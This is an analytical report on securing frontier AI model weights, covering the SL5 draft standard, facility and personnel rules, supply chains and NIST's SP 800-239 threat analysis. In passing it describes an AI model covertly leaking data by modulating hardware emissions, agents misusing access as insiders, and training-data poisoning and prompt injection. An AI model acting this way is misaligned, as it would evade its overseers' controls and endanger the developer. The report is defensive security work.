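The company Taalas goes further and builds a model's weights permanently into a chip. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), such a chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as an ordinary accelerator. The server has no file of weights to steal, but the factory needs design files that contain the weights, so the developer has to trust the factory. Developers can't train a model on such a chip because its weights never change.

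All these methods work best for finished models. Gekker and colleagues observed that most work on confidential computing has focused on running models, although training involves equally sensitive material. The SL5 draft covers training, where its hardest unsolved problem arises.

### Training at several sites

Developers increasingly want to train one model at several sites, since few places can supply enough power for all the chips. The draft prohibits direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Data too large for the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted drives.

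Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion weights and exchange two bytes of corrections per weight, or 2 terabytes each time. At 1 megabit per second, each exchange would take 185 days. A courier could deliver the data on drives in a day, but ordinary training combines the results from all the chips every few seconds. Some newer methods let each site work alone for several hundred steps between exchanges. At five seconds a step, one delivery a day would mean more than 17,000 steps between exchanges.

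Thiergart and colleagues concede that the rule may make such training infeasible. They suggest one "speculative" workaround, which they don't claim anyone has tried. The sites would exchange drives daily during reinforcement learning, the stage where a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. This stage may suit the rule better than others because the sites can do much of the practicing separately.

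They would consider relaxing the rule if long-distance links could be secured against a leading state. The cap does not cover these links, so attackers who defeated both encryptors on a 10-gigabit line could record the whole model in 13 minutes, and the 93 days of protection would be lost. The security of the weights would depend on two commercial devices that may not be strong enough to stop such an attacker. Until someone shows that they are, the strict rule makes sense for the most dangerous models, even though it favors companies that can build one enormous site. A company with several smaller sites could still use them to train different models or run finished ones. The June version did not settle whether to relax the rule.

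### The cost in research speed

The ban on interactive coding may slow researchers more than any loss of chip performance. People who study a model's internal workings often try something, look at the result and immediately try something else. In an enclave, every new program would first need testing and a signature. Researchers could experiment freely on less capable models outside, but those may not behave like the model they are worried about. Engineers would also lose some tools they use to make training faster. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's confidential mode turns off detailed timing and performance tracing because it could leak secrets.

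*AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, calls for standards that protect training "without impacting researcher productivity or training efficiency". The SL5 draft doesn't meet that test. Three of the paper's authors also contributed to the draft, so the disagreement is among people who support strong security. Anthropic also seems ambivalent. The draft's acknowledgments list four Anthropic employees, but two months after publication the company postponed its own work on isolated networks.

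The Task Force's main answer is that companies need only prepare for SL5 now. They can keep working as they do today and put it into effect when their models become dangerous enough. The draft also keeps most research outside the enclaves, so people and models can try things quickly. If models do much of the research by the time SL5 takes effect, fewer people will have to work under the restrictions.

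This answers the complaint about daily work well, but not the one about money. A company would have to pay for special buildings and chips years before it knew whether it needed them, while its competitors spent the same money on computing power. The six-month switch is also optimistic, because researchers who had never worked in an enclave would have to rebuild their tools and habits in that time. Results from Anthropic's prototype environments could replace some of this guesswork with figures.

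## March 2026: the same draft's rules for buildings, staff and suppliers

An air gap offers little protection if a spy can recruit the person who maintains the servers or tamper with the servers before delivery, so the SL5 draft standard also sets rules for buildings, staff and suppliers. For buildings, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive classified information. Intelligence agencies call such a room a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility). Fisher explains in *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) that a SCIF often looks like any other office apart from its heavy doors and odd-looking locks.

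### What ICD 705 requires

The directive, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Agencies may store, process or discuss sensitive compartmented information only in an accredited facility (SCIF). Only the head of an intelligence agency, or an official acting for that person, can accredit one.

A companion standard, ODNI's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), treats the walls, floor, ceiling, doors and windows as one continuous barrier, which must resist break-ins and show visible damage if someone gets through it secretly. *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), from ODNI's counterintelligence center (NCSC), gives the construction details. The basic wall has three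 layers of wallboard, sound insulation and sealed edges. It also needs steel mesh or plywood if staff may leave secret material outside safes and the site has no outer layer of security, such as a fence or a controlled building.

Thiergart and colleagues replace classified information with protected weights and related secrets, and government clearance with company clearance. Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building.

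Letting the company accredit itself removes an important check. In a government project, the site security manager must report violations to the accrediting official within three business days, and a different official decides on waivers. Under the draft, one employee could run the project, find its faults and approve it anyway, while the company waits to use an expensive building. But a company with only commercial models has little choice but to accredit itself, because a SCIF needs a government sponsor from the start of planning. Thiergart and colleagues list self-accreditation among their open questions. An independent assessor, which the withdrawn diffusion rule required every year, would restore part of the check.

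### Zones, doors and cables

The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. A Red Zone is any area with equipment that can reach protected information over the network, so the category includes a researcher's office in the city as well as the data hall. A Black Zone has no network path to that information. Both can be in the same building, so a company can keep its reception desk and payroll staff outside the hardened area.

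Under the draft, every Red Zone entrance must have a vestibule with two interlocking doors (PE-3(8)). The second door stays locked until the first has closed and the system has identified the person inside, while sensors check that nobody has followed them in. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing inside the Red Zone (SC-15(3)).

Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 if it is locked in approved containers. The draft does not specify which limit applies to a data hall. Running servers hold the weights in open racks, so the five-minute limit seems to fit better.

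The draft requires all weight-enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone to run through a protected distribution system, which encloses the cables in hardened, alarmed conduit (SC-8(5)). Government rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but extending it to encrypted traffic makes sense because a spy who taps the line can store the traffic and wait for a way to decrypt it. The draft's overview mentions the conduit only for "nearby connections", but the control itself has no distance limit. Read literally, it could require hundreds of miles of alarmed conduit between a data center and a distant office, though the drafters probably had buildings on the same campus in mind.

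### Reading a computer through the wall

A wire gives off electromagnetic waves whenever its current changes. A computer switches currents billions of times a second in patterns that depend on its data, so a sensitive receiver nearby can sometimes recover some of that data. Signals also leak along power lines. The US government calls this problem, and the defenses against it, TEMPEST.

The main defense is a Faraday cage, a closed metal shell. Waves that hit the metal move its electrons, which creates an opposing field that cancels most of the signal. Engineers measure the effect in decibels, and every 10 decibels cuts the signal's power to a tenth. Under the draft, a Red Zone has shielding in its walls and conditioned power (PE-19(1)). Servers that process covered models also sit in shielded racks rated at 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz (SA-4), which let through one ten-billionth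 of the signal's power. A signal in open air would weaken by the same factor if the listener moved from 10 meters away to 1,000 kilometers away.

A shield works only if it has no gaps, but a rack needs openings for power, data and cooling. Optical fiber can carry the data as light, and filters can remove unwanted signals from the power line. Cooling is harder because a rack of recent accelerators can give off more than 100 kilowatts of heat. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding.

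Stray emissions are a bigger threat to small secrets than to the weights. A spy who could read 1,000 bits a second through the wall would get a 256-bit encryption key in a quarter of a second, but would need 36 years to get a trillion weights compressed to 1.15 bits each. However, the key may be enough to decrypt a stolen copy of the weights. The draft also considers a model that varies its hardware's emissions to send messages out. The cap on outgoing data would not stop this, because it applies only to network connections.

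On government projects, a government TEMPEST specialist gives final direction on these defenses, according to the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024). The specialist can consult classified lists of threats at particular locations. A private company has no access to these lists, so it has to guess how much shielding is enough or pay for the maximum.

### Construction time and cost

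Fisher estimates that a compliant area costs several times as much as traditional office space. That estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a shielded data hall, where power and cooling account for much of the cost. According to ODNI's standard, shielding costs significantly more to add later, which supports the draft's emphasis on early planning.

Lawyers at Holland & Knight estimate that accreditation alone takes 12 to 18 months (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025, *Leasing SCIF Space*). The property firm Cushman & Wakefield estimates that planning, construction and accreditation together take 12 to 24 months or longer (*ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*). A company that started in December 2026 and took 24 months would finish at the end of 2028, within the Task Force's target but with little room for delay.

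It might also build to rules that are about to change. In January 2025 the director of national intelligence told SCIF owners to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Stolley and colleagues described that year's changes, which included stricter shielding, as the largest since 2010. But in May 2026, according to Cushman & Wakefield, the counterintelligence center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. The 2021 specification remained in force, with a revision on the way. Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 and an overlay written for AI data centers.

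### Five levels of staff

The draft assigns every job a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5 based on the access it gives (PS-2). SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. eCFR's *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements* sets out the government's three levels for national security positions, which are based on how much damage the holder could do.

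| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background questionnaire and basic checks | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Questionnaire and deeper checks | Closer than for SenL-2 | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and references | Closer again | Give notice of travel and accept two-person approval |
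| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, at the greatest depth | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

A separate framework document has the detailed rules. The screening questionnaire is a private version of the SF-86, the long form that applicants for US security clearances fill in. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. A joint team from security, legal and human resources can suspend someone's access between screenings if warning signs appear (PM-12).

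Two people, including at least one SenL-5 custodian, must approve operations on the weights (AC-3(2)). The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. With fixed pairs, a spy could recruit one pair and act the next day. If the company instead picks two of 20 approvers at random each day, a spy who has recruited two of them will wait about six months on average for them to be paired.

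Another two-person rule applies to the rooms (PE-2(3)). Two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, and anyone who isn't SenL-5 staff, including suppliers' technicians, must be escorted by a SenL-5 employee. Meta's Llama cluster had about eight unexpected interruptions a day. If half of those had required a repair by hand, SenL-5 staff would have had to supervise about four visits a day.

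The room rule also seems to cover far more people than the drafters intended. Researchers' offices that connect to the SL5 Network are in Red Zones, so a researcher who never works with the weights would still need SenL-5 or a permanent escort. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later web version of the screening control, refers to people with unescorted access to weight enclaves, a much smaller group. The next version of the standard should specify which group needs SenL-5.

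### What an employer cannot check

A private employer can verify degrees, call references and search public records, but it cannot search intelligence files to learn whether a foreign service has already approached an applicant. Records from other countries may be unavailable or unreliable, and since 1988 federal law has barred most private employers from using lie detectors.

State law is another obstacle in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must generally disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the applicant request the report. A suspected spy could therefore see the evidence against them. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, according to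 Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

Monitoring staff after hiring raises similar problems. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much monitoring California's privacy laws and Illinois's biometric data law would allow. They are also unsure how to vet foreign citizens and overseas staff to an equivalent standard.

### Should laboratory staff have government clearances?

The SL5 Task Force is developing both a government partnership and the private SenL system, and considers the partnership the stronger option. Government investigators can use intelligence files and keep their suspicions secret. An interview with an applicant's former manager is a weak defense against a recruit trained by a leading state's intelligence service. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also includes personnel security in a proposed national program to reach SL5.

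The strongest objection to clearances is the loss of foreign talent. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, but Just Security cites figures showing that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Excluding the noncitizens among them would slow American developers and might send some researchers to China. Clearances would also give the government a say in whom a private company may employ, and cleared employees have leaked secrets before.

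A rule based on nationality can disrupt access for everyone, as happened in June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on June 30. A presidential memorandum issued earlier that month, NSPM-11, took a more cooperative approach and directed the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies protect their models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting".

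Just Security proposes matching background checks to the job. Most staff would need only checks of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who work with unreleased models or run dangerous tests would also answer questions about foreign travel, contacts and financial ties. The few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would have to meet criteria close to those for a government security clearance. Government investigators could withhold sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation.

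This plan is better than clearances for everyone because it applies the strictest checks to the people who could do the most damage. Its weakness is that an employee who loses a job because of a secret recommendation may never learn the reason, and the company cannot tell whether the government has made a mistake. The plan also depends on keeping the top group small. If SenL-5 covered every researcher in a Red Zone office, most of the objections to general clearances would apply to it too.

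### One server, from factory to rack

The supplier rules mostly apply NIST's SP 800-161 to hardware. The company keeps an inventory of its direct suppliers, what each provides and how critical it is (SR-13). It then continuously assesses these suppliers, including for foreign ownership or control (SR-6). A server passes through the following controls.

| Step | What has to happen | Control |
|---|---|---|
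| Contract | The buyer specifies security features before the chip maker finishes the design | SA-4 |
| Design | The maker documents how those features work together and screens its key staff | SA-17, SA-21 |
| Chip production | The maker protects the chip against tampering at every stage | SR-9(1) |
| Assembly | Subcontractors accept the same security terms, and parts come from approved manufacturers | SR-3(3), SR-11 |
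| Before acceptance | The buyer tests a sample of accelerators to see whether the security features work | SR-5(2) |
| Before first use | Inspectors look for tampering with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests | SR-10 |
| Entry to the Red Zone | Two authorized people are present, and an escort stays with any outside technician | PE-2(3) |
| Installation | Technicians place the server in a shielded rack | SA-4 |
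| First start | The chip checks its firmware and proves its identity | SI-7(9), SI-7(10), IA-3 |
| In service | Inspectors examine the hardware again from time to time | SR-10 |

Unlike the diffusion rule, version 0.1 has no dedicated control for shipping from factory to data center, so the inspection before first use has to catch any tampering in transit.

Sampling before acceptance can catch a design flaw, because every chip has the flaw and a good test of one can reveal it, but it is likely to miss a few altered chips. If a company buys 100,000 accelerators and a spy has altered ten of them, a random sample of 1,000 has just under a 10 percent chance of including even one altered chip. The draft sets no sample size. Inspecting every critical part would help, but an X-ray may not reveal a tiny change inside a chip with billions of transistors.

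The draft calls for more than one source for critical parts where feasible (SR-3(1)), but few companies make frontier accelerators. To pass requirements down to subcontractors (SR-3(3)), the chip maker has to put the developer's terms into its contracts with memory makers and assemblers, which may have other customers waiting. The Defense Department's Trusted Foundry program, which approves secure chip suppliers, is open to private companies only if they are working for the government. The draft suggests custom development for parts that nobody can make trustworthy (SA-20), which is realistic for management software but not for an entire accelerator.

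### Outside data, the unsolved problem

Thiergart and colleagues compare outside data to hardware, since both can bring a hidden attack into the facility. An attacker might publish web pages that teach a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, knowing a developer will collect them for training. Other data might contain instructions meant to manipulate a model that processes it during code review. An air gap does not stop either attack, because the developer carries the data across it.

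The staging area for outside data must therefore be physically separate from internal systems (AC-4). Automatic detectors there scan the data for hostile content (AC-4(15)). Data that passes can enter. Anything suspicious or ambiguous goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample (AC-4(9)).

Reviewers could read only a small part of a training set. If detectors flagged 0.1 percent of Llama's 15.6 trillion training tokens, and a person could read 20,000 tokens an hour, reviewing the flagged text would take about 390 people a full year. Flagging less text would reduce the work but let more attacks through.

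The data that the detectors miss is a worse problem. If an attacker plants 1,000 documents and the detectors catch 99 percent of them, ten reach the training set, and AC-4(9) does not require a person to review those ten. The draft describes even the best available defenses as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and calls for more research. An auditor could confirm that the staging area is separate and that nobody bypasses it, but not that the data leaving it is safe.

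The draft also tells companies to keep samples of the attacks they find and to record which version of a detector screened each dataset, so that they can rescan old data as detectors improve. However, a company may have trained several models on a poisoned document by the time a better detector finds it.

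## July 2026: NIST's first draft on AI data center security

NIST published its own first document on AI data center security on July 27, 2026, four months after the SL5 draft. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), numbered SP 800-239, describes how an AI data center differs from a supercomputer, lists the threats to it and suggests some defenses. It is a threat and gap analysis and, unlike the SL5 draft with its 43 controls, contains no requirements for a company to comply with. NIST intends it as preparation for later guidelines.

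### From the AI Action Plan to a draft

Guo works in NIST's Computer Security Division, part of the laboratory responsible for SP 800-53. Tomlinson works at the AI center, which was still called CAISI in July. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends much the same pairing to develop a full standard, with help from the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

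The draft cites the AI Action Plan's call for new standards for high-security AI data centers, but that call was about data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. By law, NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems unless the officials in charge of those systems approve, so SP 800-239 does not automatically apply in those data centers. The draft covers AI data centers in general, including commercial ones, whose owners may use the document or ignore it.

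NIST held a virtual workshop on July 22 and 23, organized with the Defense Department's supercomputing program. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), the workshop was meant to hear what the field needs and discuss future directions. According to the agenda from NIST (2026), Guo presented the analysis and Thiergart presented the SL5 draft. A RAND researcher gave a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard", so RAND may be turning at least one of its levels into something firmer than the benchmarks of 2024. Another speaker from the SL5 project presented "AI705", an overlay on ICD 705 for frontier AI data centers. The SL5 draft had suggested in March that such an overlay might be needed.

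Nobody from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI was on the list of speakers, although their staff may have attended. The closest was an engineer from Amazon's cloud business, who compared the security of supercomputers and AI systems.

SP 800-239 came out four days after the workshop, too soon for the discussions to have changed it much. Its 50 references include neither RAND's study nor the SL5 draft. The public could comment until September 25. NIST does not appear to have published the comments or a revised version, but anyone can request the comments under the Freedom of Information Act.

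By the end of July, NIST had held the workshop listed in its March plan and published a first draft of the gap analysis, but it had not published the baseline or the overlay.

### Why NIST started from supercomputers

Much of the design of AI data centers comes from supercomputers. NIST had two documents on supercomputers to build on, both with Guo as lead author.

The older document, SP 800-223, divides a supercomputer into four zones and describes the threats to each (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024). It is described in its own text as "a conceptual guide, not a checklist of requirements". Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) then turned the guide into an overlay, SP 800-234, which NIST finished in May 2026. NIST seems to be planning the same sequence for AI. The supercomputer overlay took 27 months from the final guide. The AI analysis is still a draft, so at that pace an AI overlay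 would arrive in late 2028 at the earliest.

The most useful idea in NIST's draft *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) is to apply one control differently in each zone. For example, only administrators may log in to the management and storage zones, while ordinary users may enter only the computing machines that the scheduler has assigned to them. The draft took 287 controls from the moderate baseline and added one. It commented on 60 of these and left the rest, about four-fifths, unchanged.

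Some of the choices in the draft overlay would suit a frontier developer badly. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues observed that scientists may value security only if it doesn't noticeably slow their research, and the overlay makes allowances for that. For example, a supercomputer produces so many log entries that recording them all can slow it down, so the overlay allows operators to record fewer. It gives priority to logs from the management zone, then the access zone, with storage and computing last. In an AI data center, the storage and computing zones hold the weights and checkpoints. Guo and Tomlinson want "real-time logging at every data touchpoint", so NIST will have to reverse this order or find a way to keep logs that slows the machine less.

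The draft overlay also added no guidance to SC-7, the control on network boundaries, and left out the enhancement against exfiltration and the one on dual authorization. It did not comment on any personnel or supply-chain controls. The catalog's general wording in these areas could be enough for supercomputer centers, but it is among the parts that most need adapting to protect model weights.

### The four zones

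The **computing zone** is where the accelerators train models and answer requests. The chips in one rack exchange data over very fast short links, and a second network joins the racks. Each accelerator has its own stacked memory, which holds weights and other data that the chip needs constantly. An AI data center has far more accelerators than a supercomputer. It also uses less precise numbers, because rounding affects training less than it affects a physics simulation.

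The **data storage zone** holds training data, finished models and checkpoints. Supercomputers rely mostly on file systems that many machines can read at once. AI data centers add object storage, which keeps each item under an identifying number and offers little more than commands to store and fetch items. A thief who can send the fetch command for a checkpoint can copy it without any other access to the storage system. File systems have a similar weakness. The 2024 guide warned that a rogue machine that connects to one gains complete control of all its data.

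The **access zone** connects the data center to the outside world. In a supercomputer, it handles logins and file transfers. An AI data center that serves customers also needs an AI gateway, which receives their requests, passes each to a suitable server, counts the tokens and filters forbidden content. Other machines in this zone move large datasets in and out.

In its description of the access zone, SP 800-239 mentions in one sentence that some high-security data centers can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, but it gives no figure. RAND, Anthropic and the SL5 Task Force all treat a limit on outgoing data as one of the main defenses against the theft of weights, but SP 800-239 does not include one among its recommended measures.

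The **management zone** controls the other three zones. It contains the job scheduler, the system of user accounts and the security team's monitoring tools, and administrators use it to configure every machine. An intruder here could reach everything. The 2024 guide noted that, in some configurations, full administrator rights on one computing machine amount to the same rights on all of them.

The zones in SP 800-239 help to locate a problem, but they don't separate the weights from everything else. A machine that trains a company's best model and one that runs a small public model are both in the computing zone. The SL5 draft puts the systems that handle weights in their own enclaves inside the wider network.

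### Fourteen kinds of trouble

SP 800-239 sorts the threats under 14 headings. They fall into roughly five groups.

| Group | Headings in the draft |
|---|---|
| Hardware and firmware | Firmware integrity; accelerator vulnerability; silent data corruption |
| Sharing and connections | Virtual environments; multiple tenants; training across several data centers |
| Data and suppliers | Data quality, provenance and security; supply chain |
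| People and programs that attack | Insiders; prompt-based exploitation; denial of service; new weak points and AI-powered attacks |
| Running the facility | Scale; regulation, logging and audits |

Several items on the list involve no attacker. Silent data corruption, for instance, happens when a faulty chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. It still belongs on the list because a developer whose model gets worse for no obvious reason has to work out whether a chip is defective or someone has tampered with the run.

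Guo and Tomlinson don't estimate, as RAND did, which attackers could carry out each attack or how often they would succeed. They barely rank the headings, apart from calling firmware threats "among the most significant". They also report that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack on it has fallen "by more than 1,000 since 2018". This is one of their few statistics, and it is unusable because it has no unit and could mean days or a thousandfold drop.

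### Beneath the operating system

Firmware starts before the operating system and has more control over the machine, so security software that runs on the operating system may not detect an attack on the firmware. The baseboard management controller, a small computer on each server, is an especially attractive target because it can switch the server off, change its startup settings and install new firmware. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found leaked passwords, insecure remote interfaces and ways to get from the controller into the server itself.

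An intruder could steal the password for one controller and use it to install altered startup firmware. When the server restarted, it would load the intruder's code before the normal operating system. Erasing the disk and reinstalling everything would not remove the altered firmware, which is stored on a separate chip on the motherboard. If the controllers share a password, the intruder could repeat this across the cluster. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 controllers, at eight accelerators and one controller per server.

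An attacker could also get in without a stolen password. Some cloud companies rent out whole physical servers, and a customer with that much control could plant malicious firmware before returning the machine for the next customer to use.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a protected component that checks the firmware before the server runs it. This should catch the altered startup code. But an intruder with a valid password could still shut down thousands of servers, because that requires no altered code. The draft recommends no measure for the controllers. NIST's older documents are more helpful here. The 2024 guide puts controllers on a separate network that only authorized administrators can enter, and the draft overlay directs operators to separate the administrators' route to the management zone from the users' route.

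### Shared chips

Many AI data centers have several tenants, and the operator may split even a single accelerator among them so that it doesn't sit idle. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" among three parties. Tenants want to keep their data private, the owner of a model wants to protect its weights, and the operator has to guard against hostile programs from either.

The simplest danger is data left in an accelerator's memory. Suppose a developer runs Llama 3.1 405B, compressed to one byte per weight, on a server with eight accelerators. Each accelerator holds about 50 gigabytes of weights. If the operator gives one to another tenant without clearing its memory, the new tenant may be able to read up to an eighth of the model. SP 800-239 describes this danger but doesn't recommend a remedy. The 2024 guide's remedy is to reset the accelerators, restart the machine and check its firmware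 between jobs, though it says operators have to balance this against keeping the machines in use.

A tenant may also be able to damage a neighbor's model. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that electrical interference changes bits in the rows beside them. Guo and Tomlinson cite research from 2025 that used Rowhammer on a graphics chip and made models much less accurate. One changed bit can matter because of how computers store fractions. In a common 16-bit format, five bits record the size of the number, and switching on the highest of them multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 would become about 655.

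Operators usually separate tenants with software, such as containers, which package a program to run in isolation from others on the same machine. A flaw in that software can let a hostile program reach the host machine or another tenant's memory. Confidential computing would protect tenants better, within the limits that the SL5 draft describes.

### Poisoned packages and models

AI developers build on a lot of software that others publish. In the December 2022 attack on PyTorch, which RAND had also cited, the attacker uploaded a malicious package under the name torchtriton, which belonged to a component that test versions of PyTorch needed. For about five days, people who installed those versions could get the attacker's package instead. In 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge planted malicious code in projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, sites where developers share code and models.

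Finished models can carry attacks too. Some model file formats can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file, so a researcher who downloads a free model to compare it with the company's own might let an intruder into the computing zone. Guo and Tomlinson also warn of poisoned training data and of hardware that a state has altered before delivery. They attribute the hardware risk partly to buyers who are in a hurry for scarce chips and have little time to check them.

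### Insiders, including AI agents

Employees, contractors and administrators can steal a model, sabotage it or expose it by accident. Guo and Tomlinson add that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are now "insiders" too. An agent that writes code or repairs a cluster needs passwords and access to files, as an engineer does. It might misuse them because an attacker has planted instructions in something it reads, or because it pursues its task in a way nobody intended.

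The SL5 draft also treats a misbehaving model as an insider. But NIST's division of the work could leave a gap, because SP 800-239 assigns personnel security to a separate effort, and checks on references and finances don't apply to an agent. Giving each agent its own identity, the narrowest permissions its task allows and a log it cannot edit might work. SP 800-239 recommends continuous checks on every user and program, which is a start, but it does not discuss agents' permissions. If the personnel security effort doesn't cover them either, agents will be subject to fewer rules than other insiders.

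### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation copies a model's behavior without taking its weights, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. The attacker sends the model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains another model to answer in the same way. The copy is usually imperfect because it learns only what the questions brought out, and the attacker needs a reasonably good model to start from.

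Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this, because they allow answers to paying customers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes of text, roughly 1 percent of the size of Llama's weights at one byte per weight. At $10 per million tokens, those answers would cost an attacker $10,000. If the attacker spreads the questions over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, each account asks only ten a day, as an ordinary user might.

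Guo and Tomlinson list distillation with other attacks that work through a model's input. Some of these map the categories a model uses or look for inputs it gets wrong, while prompt injection hides instructions in text the model will read. Against distillation, they recommend logging every question and answer and having another AI system screen the questions. They concede that the attacker may send only legitimate queries. Screening questions one at a time would then find nothing, so the operator has to look for patterns across accounts, such as many new customers working through the same list of topics. The logs make that possible, but they also contain many private customer conversations that the operator has to protect.

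A developer that keeps its best model for internal use avoids the problem of distillation, as the SL5 draft assumes. For other developers, protecting weights and preventing distillation are separate tasks, because competitors could copy much of a model by training on its outputs even if its weights were perfectly protected.

### Six groups of measures

The recommendations take up about three pages. Guo and Tomlinson describe them as a foundation and not a comprehensive list.

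| Group | Most specific advice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access zone | Log queries and answers; screen prompts with AI | Which patterns should raise an alarm |
| Monitoring and compliance | Track access to data and models, and their versions | What to log first if logging slows the cluster |
| Zero trust and trusted hardware | Check every user, device and program continuously; use a root of trust and confidential computing | Which physical attacks the hardware must resist |
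| Human oversight | Require a person's approval before a model goes into production | Whether copying weights needs approval too, and from how many people |
| Fault tolerance | Redo only the lost part of a training step | How to protect checkpoints |
| Security and verification by design | Plan tests and monitoring from the start | Which tests a data center has to pass |

The measures include no numerical limits, no testing schedule and no references to controls in SP 800-53. They also do not vary with the value of the model, so a data center that runs a free public model gets the same advice as one that trains a frontier model. The word "weights" does not appear in this part of the draft.

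Its advice on zero trust shows the problem with staying so general. Zero trust means that no user or machine gets access merely because it is inside the network. Guo and Tomlinson write that this approach prevents an attacker from stealing the model "even if one component is compromised", but that depends on which component it is. The checks may well keep an intruder who takes over an office server away from the weights, but a machine in the training job already has permission to exchange weights with the others when an intruder takes it over.

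The most detailed technical advice is about reliability. When a machine fails in the middle of a training step, the others can redo its share of the work instead of sending the whole cluster back to the last checkpoint. This saves time and money. It could also improve security, because a cluster that rarely needs its checkpoints could save fewer of them, leaving less for a thief to copy. Guo and Tomlinson do not mention this benefit. They discuss checkpoints only as a way to recover from failures, never as copies of the model that someone could steal. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* had identified that omission in February as one of six gaps.

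RAND's bribed engineer could easily get past these measures. The engineer requests a late checkpoint from the storage system, which confirms the engineer's genuine identity and permissions and logs the request. The draft calls for human approval of "critical actions", but its examples concern putting the wrong model into production, so a company could reasonably decide that copying a checkpoint doesn't count. The engineer then sends the file out over a connection that may have no transfer limit. A careful company would stop this at several points, but only by relying on its own judgment or RAND's list.

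SP 800-239 should be judged as a first draft. The 2024 guide was similarly broad, and the overlay that followed it had specific advice for each zone. Naming the zones and threats also gives operators, chip makers and officials the shared terms they will need before they can agree on limits. But NIST did not use all the material it had. SP 800-239 does not cite SP 800-218A, NIST's own guidance on secure AI development, which already has advice on protecting weights.

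Companies still have some reason to take the draft seriously. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that NIST's publications have often become part of federal contracts and regulators' expectations. Wiley also notes that the draft treats security as a duty shared by operators, tenants and model owners, but emphasizes operators more when it discusses measures. That could leave a gap where a developer rents its chips, since the operator may have no say in which of the developer's employees can open the weights. In its present form, though, SP 800-239 would make a poor contract term because its wording is too vague. If a lease required an operator to keep its gateway "rigorously monitored and secured", as the draft advises, the two sides could easily disagree about what that required, and an auditor would have no measurable standard to apply.

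### What the companion effort has to cover

Guo and Tomlinson use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment of such a facility. They leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to what they call "a correlative initiative". The clause in the January 2025 order called for standards on cyber, supply-chain and physical security, so SP 800-239 covers only part of what the clause called for.

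| Security named in the 2025 order | Threats that SP 800-239 describes | Defenses it suggests | Left to the companion effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Most of the 14 headings | All six groups, in general terms | Controllers for power and cooling |
| Supply-chain | Altered hardware, malicious software, poisoned data and models | Firmware checks at startup; no rules for choosing or inspecting suppliers | The supply chain as a whole |
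| Physical | Attacks on power and cooling and tampering with equipment, both only in passing | None | Perimeter, building, power and cooling |

The 2025 clause did not list personnel separately, and SP 800-239 treats insiders as a threat but sets no rules for hiring or vetting personnel.

NIST has not published the companion document or a date for it. CAISI is probably leading the work. At the workshop, Tomlinson gave a talk on a framework for an AI data center security standard and led the session on construction, power and physical security. The workshop also had separate discussion groups for facilities and for the supply chain.

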